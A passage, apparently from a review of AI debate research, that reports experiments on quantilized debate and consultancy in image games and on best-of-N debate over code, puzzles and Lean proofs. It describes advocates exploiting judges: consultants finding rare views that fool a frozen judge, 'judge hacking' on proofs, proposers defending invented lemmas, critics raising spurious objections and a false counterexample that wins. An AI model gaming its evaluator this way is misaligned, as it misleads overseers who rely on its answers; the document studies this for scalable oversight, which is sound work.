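To adjust how hard the players optimise, the researchers used quantilization, a method Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers consider reasonably safe, such as things a person might do. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction. At 100%, it samples from the original distribution, and as the fraction shrinks towards zero, it becomes a full optimiser.

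The random choice limits the damage from a badly specified goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer picking from the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so its expected harm is at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. These limits hold even for harms that nobody thought to include in the score.

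Best-of-N has the same ceiling. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1/N raises every option it keeps to that ceiling and never picks the others, so it selects somewhat harder. Its divergence is log N, which is 2.77 nats for N = 16, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. Perfect play in the image game always picks one view out of 58,905, which puts it about 11 nats from random play.

In the image game, the original distribution is a random choice of cells. For each class, the consultant ranks all the views by the judge's confidence in that class and averages the confidence over the top k. It names the class with the highest average and reveals one of that class's top k views at random. At k = 1 the consultant plays perfectly, and at k = 58,905 it reveals random cells. In debate, both players choose each move at random from their own top k.

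The researchers randomised the cells but not the named class, because a player that named classes at random would be right about 10% of the time. They also point out that their weakened players choose partly at random but predict the rest of the game perfectly, so they are not much like weak human players.

Quantilization does not always beat copying the safe distribution. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) gave agents misleading scores in three simple control tasks and video games. Quantilizers did better than full optimisers in all three, but clearly beat imitation of human play in only one. Carey also proved that quantilization offers the best guarantee only when no action can be much better than its score suggests.

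### The frozen judge

The first experiments used a judge trained on random views and then kept fixed. The table shows the judge's accuracy from one random view and the proposer's accuracy under three conditions. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier of the same design that sees the whole image.

| Pictures | Judge, one random view | Proposer, random play | Consultancy, perfect play | Four-turn debate, perfect play | Classifier, whole picture |
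|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

As the consultant optimised harder, the accuracy of its own answer fell on all six sets, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. The decline was almost steady, and accuracy never rose more than 0.17 points above its starting level on any set. With perfect play on whitened FashionMNIST, the consultant was right less often than the judge would have been after seeing four random cells.

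The three largest drops were on the whitened sets. On the ordinary pictures, consultancy lost between 3.1 and 8.2 points. Whitening uses each picture's label, even for test pictures, and the whole-picture classifier did better on whitened clothing than on the originals. Whitening may therefore add information about the class that ordinary pictures lack, so the smaller drops are probably the better guide.

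In debate, the proposer was about as accurate with perfect play as with random play, with differences ranging from 4.0 points lower to 1.8 points higher. Its accuracy with perfect play was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than in consultancy.

### Why random evidence was hard to beat

With random play, the consultant names the class that the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 views of the image. Each view shows only a fragment and is often misleading, but the mistakes differ between views and mostly cancel out. On MNIST, averaging raised accuracy from 60.6% to 93.5%, and debate with perfect play added less than two percentage points.

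Averaging over random evidence is therefore a much harder baseline to beat than the single random view that Irving and colleagues used. On MNIST, debate gains almost 35 points over one random view, but averaging achieves nearly all of that gain without any player choosing evidence. With optimisation at its best setting for debate and both players equally strong, debate beat the averaging baseline by at most 2.9 points, on whitened FashionMNIST, and by less than one point on four of the six datasets.

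An invented example shows why optimising makes the answer worse. Suppose the picture is a 4. Averaged over all views, the judge gives "4" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 15%. Its confidence in "4" never exceeds 97%, but one strange view makes it 99% sure of "9". A consultant playing at random names 4, while one playing perfectly finds the strange view and names 9. One such view in 58,905 is enough to change the answer, and a judge trained only on random views has almost never seen one.

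In debate, the proposer controls only two of the four cells. Fooling the judge usually takes a particular combination of cells, and the opponent can break it up by revealing something else. The researchers conclude that the opponent acted mostly as a regulariser, keeping the proposer away from the rare inputs that fool the judge. On their reading, the opponent did not help the judge settle questions that the judge could not otherwise have settled, which is the benefit debate should provide in theory.

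Results with unequal players support this, since strengthening the opponent made the proposer's answer only slightly more accurate. An opponent that interfered fairly clumsily was already enough. However, Irving and colleagues did expect an honest opponent to break up misleading evidence, among other things. The results show that the opponent did this but added little else.

### Judge accuracy rises before it falls

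Judge accuracy followed a different path from proposer accuracy. On five of the six sets, the consultant's choice of evidence first raised judge accuracy and then lowered it, with a peak between 78% and 95% of the way along the optimisation dial. On the sixth, ordinary MNIST, judge accuracy rose all the way to perfect play.

On whitened MNIST, for instance, as optimisation increased, judge accuracy rose from 58.0% with random cells to a peak of 79.5%, then fell to 72.0%. The accuracy of the consultant's own answers fell from 94.7% to 72.0% over the same range. An experimenter who measured only judge accuracy would have concluded that optimisation helps until late in the range, even though it had been damaging the consultant's answers from early on.

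A stronger opponent also moved the two measures in opposite directions. The proposer's answer became more trustworthy, but the revealed cells became harder to read, so the judge did worse. When the researchers used the best optimisation level for each protocol, judges were more accurate with consultancy than with debate on four of the six sets. Debate is at some disadvantage in that comparison, because the opponent picks two of the four cells purely to confuse the judge.

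### Training the judge on the evidence it will face

In the second set of experiments, the judge kept learning. At each step, the players worked out their best moves against the current judge, which was then updated to give the true class more probability based on the evidence they had chosen.

Irving and colleagues had warned against training the judge during the game because it requires the right answers, "which is exactly what we hope to do without". The 2026 researchers accept that this is not a realistic method of oversight, but they used it to find out why debate helps. The theory assumes a judge limited only by how much it can compute. If debate beats consultancy only when the judge has biases to exploit, it helps for a different reason from the one in the theory.

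They also let some judges see which class the proposer had named. On MNIST, those judges were 94.4% accurate in consultancy and between 93.3% and 94.1% accurate in two-turn debate, depending on the scoring rule. On whitened FashionMNIST, they were 75.5% accurate in consultancy and between 75.3% and 76.1% accurate in debate. With a frozen judge and perfect play, accuracy in consultancy on those images had fallen to 50.6%, so almost all of debate's earlier lead had come from a weakness that training the judge removed.

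The judges' verdicts matched the proposer's answer almost every time, because the judges had learned mostly to believe the proposer. The proposer names whatever class will score highest, and a judge trained on the true classes gives a false claim a lower score whenever the cells show that it is false. The proposer is therefore honest where the judge could catch a lie, which makes it reasonable for the judge to believe it. With judges trained this way, neither protocol could recover about a fifth of the whitened FashionMNIST pictures that the whole-picture classifier recognised.

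Four-turn debates, where the players reveal one cell at a time, did clearly worse than two-turn debates, at 88.3% to 88.9% on MNIST. The researchers have no clear explanation, but a likely one is the limited search in these experiments. Every protocol had 1,296 judge evaluations per picture, which allowed only six candidate cells at each of four turns. With exact search against the frozen judge, four turns did about as well as two.

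The same limit complicates the comparison with the frozen judge. The consultant with a trained judge searched only 1,296 random views, 2.2% of the total, so it may have missed views that would still have fooled the judge. A side experiment is somewhat reassuring, because searching more views raised accuracy with trained judges, whereas harder optimisation had lowered it with the frozen judge. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.6% on whitened FashionMNIST when the search grew from 324 views to 1,296, and from 44.9% to 47.0% on CIFAR-10 when it grew from 144 to 1,296. Each figure comes from a single training run, though, and nobody has tested the trained judges against a perfect search.

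The side experiment also included judges trained only on random views. With these judges, the average over all views on whitened FashionMNIST was 64.6%, about 12 points below the best consultancy result. On CIFAR-10 the two were less than a point apart. Chosen evidence can therefore help a trained judge a lot on some image datasets and hardly at all on others.

### Details that changed what the judge learned

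The training worked only when the judge learned the right task. In one design, the researchers trained the judge to predict whether the proposer's class was correct, instead of naming the class itself. For ten of the thirteen judges, the proposer's accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, while the judge's training error kept decreasing. A judge trained this way can do well by predicting that the claim is wrong, as long as the proposer is wrong nine times in ten.

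The scoring rules also affected the judges' accuracy. An opponent that is a pure critic can attack without defending an alternative, so the researchers tried making the opponent name a class too, right after the proposer. But when the proposer's class was strong, the opponent's best choice was often the same class. Neither player could then gain anything, and they revealed uninformative cells. On MNIST, the accuracy of judges who could not see the named classes fell to 58.4%, while the proposer's answer was right 93.8% of the time. Letting the opponent name its class only after all the cells were visible raised the judges' accuracy to 87.8%.

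Judges who could not see the claims also did better when they knew which player had revealed each cell. On MNIST with a pure critic, hiding this information cut their accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% in two-turn debates and from 85.2% to 73.7% in four-turn ones. But accuracy was 95.8% with consultancy under the same conditions, so adding an opponent did not help even when judges benefited from knowing which cells it had revealed.

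### Polish that a judge can learn to resist

The image game clearly illustrates the test for separating skill from polish, which is whether an advocate's advantage survives once the judge learns. Against the frozen judge, extra selection found views that convinced the judge whether or not the claim was true. This is the effect polish has, even though the players wrote no text. With a trained judge, extra selection found better evidence. The consultant did the same thing in both cases, so whether selection adds skill or polish depends on the judge as well as the advocate.

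This affects how to interpret the fall in consultancy accuracy on QuALITY, where GPT-4-Turbo judged without learning from the consultants' tactics. Part of that fall may have happened because the judge was unprepared, which would fit with the fact that *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found no such fall with its fine-tuned judge. But training cannot give a judge evidence it never sees. In the image game, training closed the gap between consultancy and debate, but on the harder sets neither came close to the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image.

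Genuine cells could mislead the frozen judge, just as verified quotations could mislead judges on QuALITY. The frozen judge wrongly treated the cells it was shown as typical of the picture.

People can learn this kind of suspicion only up to a point. The researchers note that real oversight depends on human judgement, either directly or through a model that imitates people, and that training such a model too far from what people would say may create new alignment problems. The image judges also learned from thousands of labelled pictures like those in the test, but overseers will have no labelled examples for the questions they most need help with.

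Michael and colleagues argue that debate should remain useful even if judges cannot settle every question, as long as they avoid being "exploitably confidently wrong". The frozen image judge did not meet this condition, because it was most confident about views unlike any it had trained on. Teaching a judge to be unsure about unusual evidence might be easier than teaching it to get that evidence right, but the image experiments did not test this separately.

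When the judge cannot learn, the experimenter can still use the dial to limit how hard advocates optimise. In this game, the safest setting for the consultant's own answers was close to no optimisation, which worked only because random evidence was already good.

### How far the result carries

Random evidence is rarely this informative. In the researchers' example of a question about a book, a few random lines almost never help, and the average opinion of many people who each read different random lines might favour the wrong answer. QuALITY is probably similar, since Khan and colleagues chose questions that hurried readers tended to get wrong. Averaging over hurried readings would then tend to pick the wrong answer, and debate would have more to add.

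The judges also had only two convolutional layers and may have been too simple to make use of an opponent's choices. Some evidence from language models supports this. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate improved on consultancy when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

The image game also tests information asymmetry, not capability asymmetry. Arguments add little when a judge lacks only evidence, because a good enough judge could work out for itself what the visible cells imply. But an advocate can do some of the reasoning for a judge that can't work through a long proof or program.

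The researchers tried a very small version of this by letting players attach a single bit to each revealed cell. The bits had no fixed meaning, so the judge and the players had to develop one during training. The players mostly used them to repeat the class that the proposer had already named. Accuracy barely changed. In two-turn debate on whitened FashionMNIST, for example, it rose from 71.6% to 72.0%. Four bits leave little room for an argument, so the researchers suggest testing debate on tasks where the judge lacks computation rather than evidence.

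## Optimising both sides of a debate on code, puzzles and proofs

Programming problems test whether debate helps a judge that lacks reasoning ability rather than evidence, because a judge can read the whole question and solution and still not know whether the program works. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment used such problems to simulate debate training by sampling. The team applied best-of-N separately to the proposer, which writes a solution, and the critic, which attacks it, then checked whether the selected solution was correct.

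In Khan and colleagues' debates on QuALITY, advocates defended assigned answers, so selection could change their arguments but not their answers. Here the proposer writes a new solution every time, so selecting a different draft can change the answer and thereby raise or lower proposer accuracy.

### Fifty thousand debates per question

The questions came from three benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the proposer solves a competitive programming problem by writing a Python program, which must pass every hidden test. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, the proposer must get every cell of a new grid right. On miniF2F, the proposer proves a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Software can grade all three kinds of answer, but the judge did not have it.

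In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the proposer and the critic, and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged. The judge had to say whether the solution was correct by replying "yes" or "no". The judge's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The instructions forbade the critic to concede, even when the solution was right, and forbade the proposer to admit an error in its rebuttal.

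For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These form a tree that ends in 50,000 complete debates, and the judge scored every one. Arcadia Alignment then worked backwards through the tree:

1. For each critique, the proposer favours the rebuttals that leave the judge most confident in the solution. The resulting score is the value of that critique.
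2. For each solution, the critic favours the critiques with the lowest values. The result is the solution's score after the attack.
3. The proposer favours the solutions with the highest scores after the attack.

A critic can stop the proposer from submitting a wrong program that the judge prefers. Suppose the judge scores a wrong program 0.9 and a right one 0.7. If the proposer selects by these scores alone, it submits the wrong program. Now suppose the critic writes two critiques of each program. For the wrong program, one critique misses the bug and lowers the score to 0.8, while the other finds it and lowers the score to 0.1. For the right program, the critiques lower the score to 0.6 and 0.5. If the critic always uses its most damaging critique, the wrong program ends at 0.1 and the right one at 0.5, so the proposer submits the right program.

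Khan and colleagues scored drafts against a placeholder opponent, which could not expose a bug in this way. The tree tests each solution against real critiques, but selecting on the critic's actual replies also gives the proposer perfect foresight. A trained proposer would have to anticipate those replies.

### Choosing from a finite pool

To imitate best-of-10, an experimenter could draw ten of the 50 solutions at random, keep the one with the highest score and check it. One draw would give a noisy answer, so Arcadia Alignment calculated the average over all possible draws. If the draws are independent and can repeat, the solution ranked r from the bottom of a pool of N is the best of n draws with probability

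(r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that all n draws rank r or worse, and the second subtracts the chance that they all rank worse than r. With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution has a probability of 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, compared with 2% before selection. The second-best has about 15%, the ten best together have 89%, and a solution in the middle of the ranking has 0.03%.

The same rule works for the critic with the ranking reversed. It only reweights existing scores, so the team could adjust the selection pressure on each player afterwards without generating more text. But stronger selection makes the estimates less reliable. At n = 20, the top five solutions carry 88% of the weight, so the result for a question depends mostly on whether those five programs are correct.

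The tree is also expensive. Each question takes about 52,500 debater calls, which cost roughly $500 with Sonnet 4.6, plus about $3 for judging. At that rate, 28 questions cost about $14,000. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 100-step training run on debates with a 30-billion-parameter open model cost about $250. Sampling is therefore cheap only compared with training a model as capable as Sonnet. Its results also do not depend on the many settings of a training run. But every further round of debate multiplies the number of calls, so the method is impractical for long debates.

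### Results on the three tasks

The main set had 28 questions, ten of them from LiveCodeBench. Arcadia Alignment picked questions that Sonnet solved in one to four of eight attempts, which left room for improvement on every question.

| Task | Selecting against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal | Optimising the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Win rate rose, accuracy fell | Helped | Helped | No measurable difference |
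| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Helped | Helped | No measurable difference |
| miniF2F | Signs of judge hacking | Helped | Hurt | No measurable difference |

Selection against the judge alone had opposite effects on code and on puzzles, even though both used the same debater and judge. The effect depends on whether the solutions with the very highest scores are right more often than the rest. Apparently they were on ARC-AGI-1 but not on LiveCodeBench. This may be because a puzzle includes solved examples that the judge can compare with the proposed grid, whereas a judge that cannot run a program has to go by how the code looks.

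On LiveCodeBench and miniF2F, adding a critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy. This is expected if critics expose convincing wrong solutions more often than they discredit right ones. But some of the curves with a critic began to bend downwards at the strongest selection, which the team thinks may be an early sign of the proposer exploiting the debate too.

The rebuttal round helped on code and puzzles, but on proofs it lowered accuracy while the win rate rose further. Arcadia Alignment does not explain this, but the instructions suggest a reason. In a code debate, the proposer must trace its program step by step on the input the critic says will break it, and a judge can follow the trace. In a proof debate, if the critic claims that a lemma does not exist, the proposer must name the lemma and argue that it applies. A proposer that has invented a lemma and is not allowed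 to concede can only insist that it is real, and the judge has no library to look it up in.

Rebuttals made no difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the critic could agree with a solution. Arcadia's critic attacked every solution, right or wrong, so its judge needed rebuttals more. The judge's strength may also matter. Rebuttals helped the weakened judge of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues but not their standard judge, and a judge that answers in one word is closer to the weakened one.

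The 28 questions are a small and unusual sample, so the team repeated the comparison on 30 questions drawn at random from those Sonnet solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. The pattern was much the same, though rebuttals gave a larger gain on ARC-AGI-1. The team also tried two other debaters, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and two other judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B, and reports similar steps for several combinations. These checks make it less likely that one model's quirks produced the results. The team did not vary the wording of the instructions, so the checks do not show how much the results depend on it.

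### More debate or more thinking

A debate contains much more text than a solution alone, and models often do better when they can write more before answering. To control for this, Arcadia Alignment had Sonnet write new solutions with a thinking budget as long as the longest transcript, including the critique and rebuttal. The team had turned off Sonnet's hidden reasoning in the main experiments to save money.

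Extra thinking raised accuracy on all three tasks, but selection against the judge still lowered it on two of them. Debate did better than extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but worse on miniF2F. The team concludes that success on the miniF2F proofs depends mostly on long, uninterrupted reasoning, which a critic commenting on a finished proof cannot supply.

In a further test on LiveCodeBench, the team let the judge reason before each verdict and took eight verdicts per transcript. The only notable change was higher accuracy when the proposer faced the judge alone. Some of the critic's benefit in the main experiment therefore came from making up for the judge's lack of reasoning, although the critique and rebuttal still helped more than the judge's reasoning did.

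The main experiments used one-word verdicts because the probability of a single word gives a smooth score. A reasoning judge gives a simple yes or no, so eight verdicts allow only nine possible scores. Many of the 50 solutions would then tie, and selection could not rank them. However, a developer training a model would probably use a judge that reasons.

### Why a stronger critic made no clear difference

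If a critic chosen at random helps as much as one selected for its persuasiveness, a developer might not need to train the critic. Wells and colleagues observe that Arcadia's result is evidence against the importance of adversarial training, which was a large part of the case for debate.

On LiveCodeBench without rebuttals, optimising the critic had a noisy or negative effect. With rebuttals, the effect looked mildly positive when the proposer was also under strong selection. The team resampled the questions, solutions and critiques to estimate the uncertainty, and could not tell whether the gain was real. They used ten questions, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

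The invented example also suggests how a critic can matter even when optimising it does not. If the critic picks one of its two critiques at random, the wrong program scores 0.45 on average and the right one 0.55, so the proposer already submits the right program. Always using the most damaging critique widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.40, but the proposer's choice stays the same.

Optimising the critic would change which program wins if good critiques were rarer. Suppose only one critique in ten finds the bug. The wrong program then averages 0.73 against a random critic and beats the right program. A best-of-10 critic finds the bug 65% of the time and cuts the wrong program's average to about 0.35, so the right program wins. Arcadia's questions may have been too easy for this to happen often. The team suggests looking for harder questions, or for settings where the proposer has learned to beat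 an ordinary critic.

A critic that is equally harsh about every solution also leaves their ranking unchanged. This may explain why the proposer kept improving when Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics, even though the critic learned to raise spurious objections. The critic strongly condemned every solution, and in longer debates it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first, then attacked the solution in its last turn. The training algorithm compared each solution's reward with the average for eight debates on the same problem, so lowering all eight scores equally would not have affected what the proposer learned.

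### What the stronger critiques contained

Results on individual LiveCodeBench questions were clearer than the average. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten. According to Arcadia Alignment, the strongest critiques on those questions contained a numerical counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong answer. On another question, no critique contained one. The best critique there claimed that the program's search method was unreliable, but the program gave the right answer on the example it worked through. Optimising the critic lowered accuracy on that question.

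One of the published successes is less reassuring than it looks, because the proposer guessed the formula it used. The problem concerns a network with N arms of length M joined at a centre. A walker starts at the centre and moves at random, painting every point it reaches, and the program must calculate the average number of moves needed to paint them all. The proposer's formula, N × M × (N × M + N − 1), gives the sample answer of 20 for two arms of length two. A comment in its code refers to a derivation, but the program does not contain one.

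Both published critiques test the formula on two arms of length one, where it gives 6. The weaker critique finds that the true answer is also 6, calls the match accidental and argues that the formula must fail elsewhere. It left the judge's score at 0.59. The stronger critique gives the true answer as 4 and calls this a decisive counterexample, which cut the score to 0.0.

The correct answer is 5. The first move paints one end and the second returns the walker to the centre. From there, half the time the next move paints the other end, and half the time the walker spends two moves going to the painted end and back. If E is the average number of moves still needed, then E = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + E), so E = 3 and the total is 5. The judge was right to reject the formula, but based its decision on a false figure.

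This is a single transcript, and most of the successful counterexamples may have been sound, but it shows that selection favours the critique the judge believes, whether or not its arithmetic is right. The same mistake used against a correct formula would have looked just as decisive. A judge that could run the program on small inputs would catch such errors, much as the quotation checker caught invented quotations on QuALITY.

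Sonnet's lack of hidden reasoning also weakened the critics. A critic that can't reason privately tends to announce a flaw, test it, withdraw it and try another. The team notes that by the time it finds a real flaw, the judge has good reason to distrust the critic. A critic that could search privately would present only its best finding. Selecting among such critiques might give better results, but it might also produce more convincing bluffs.

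### Averaging critiques instead of choosing the strongest

A follow-up analysis posted beneath Arcadia Alignment's study separates two ways extra critiques can help. One is to average the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of how good a solution is. The other is to search the same critiques for the most damaging one. Averaging helped a lot, while searching added very little except on LiveCodeBench when the debate included rebuttals.

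The analysis calls this surprising because recent work had found that elaborate ways of combining several answers do no better than a majority vote, whereas averaging over debates in this way did about 20 points better. The result resembles that of the image game in *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, where averaging the judge's opinion over random views did nearly as well as debate.

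Averaging also complicates the comparison between Arcadia's critic and an untrained critic in real training. The tree scores a solution against an unoptimised critic by averaging over 50 critiques, whereas each solution in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' two-turn debates faced only one. Training can average out some of the noise from single critiques over many steps, but the tree removes much of it before the proposer chooses anything. The thinking control has a similar gap, because it matches the length of one transcript but not the computation used to average over many.

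### Is success under sampling necessary?

Arcadia Alignment claims that a protocol must do well under sampling to work in training. If so, researchers could discard any protocol that fails the sampling test without training on it.

The team's other claim, that a good result is not sufficient, is easier to accept, because sampling cannot show habits that carry over from one question to another. An experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggests that such habits matter. They trained on only a fifth of their mathematics problems and compared performance on those problems with performance on new ones. The gap was large when the reward came from the answer key and much smaller when it came from the judge. They conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning to solve them, perhaps because the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every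 question.

The claim that success is necessary is weaker. If all 50 sampled solutions to a problem are wrong, no critic can raise proposer accuracy on it, but training on other problems might teach the model to solve it. The experiment partly avoided this case by using questions that Sonnet sometimes answered correctly. A protocol that needs a reasoning judge could also fail when the judge gives one-word verdicts but work in training.

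The finding about critics may be a counterexample. The sampling test could lead someone to leave the critic untrained, but frozen critics gave no benefit in the training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. When they trained both roles, later versions of the critic beat earlier proposers more often during roughly the first quarter of training, so the critic was learning something. A frozen critic may be enough when the proposer's solutions come from a fixed model, but not when the proposer can learn the critic's habits. However, an untrained critic might have worked better with other prompts.

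In a footnote, the team makes a more modest argument based on Gao and colleagues' finding that sampling and reinforcement learning follow similar curves, with reinforcement learning going further along them. A curve measured under sampling might therefore have the same direction under training, even if its height differs, although the team cautions that this is less clear with two players. The training experiments on mathematics broadly fit this, since a critic protected accuracy there as it did under sampling on LiveCodeBench.

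The team also reasons that if debate training fails on tasks with checkable answers, it will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. But a task that software can grade may still be hard for a judge to follow, as the miniF2F proofs were. Some vaguer questions may depend on evidence that a judge can assess once someone points it out, as on QuALITY, and debate might help more there than on a formal proof. If a protocol fails Arcadia's test, that is a good reason to examine it closely before training with it, but not enough reason to abandon it.
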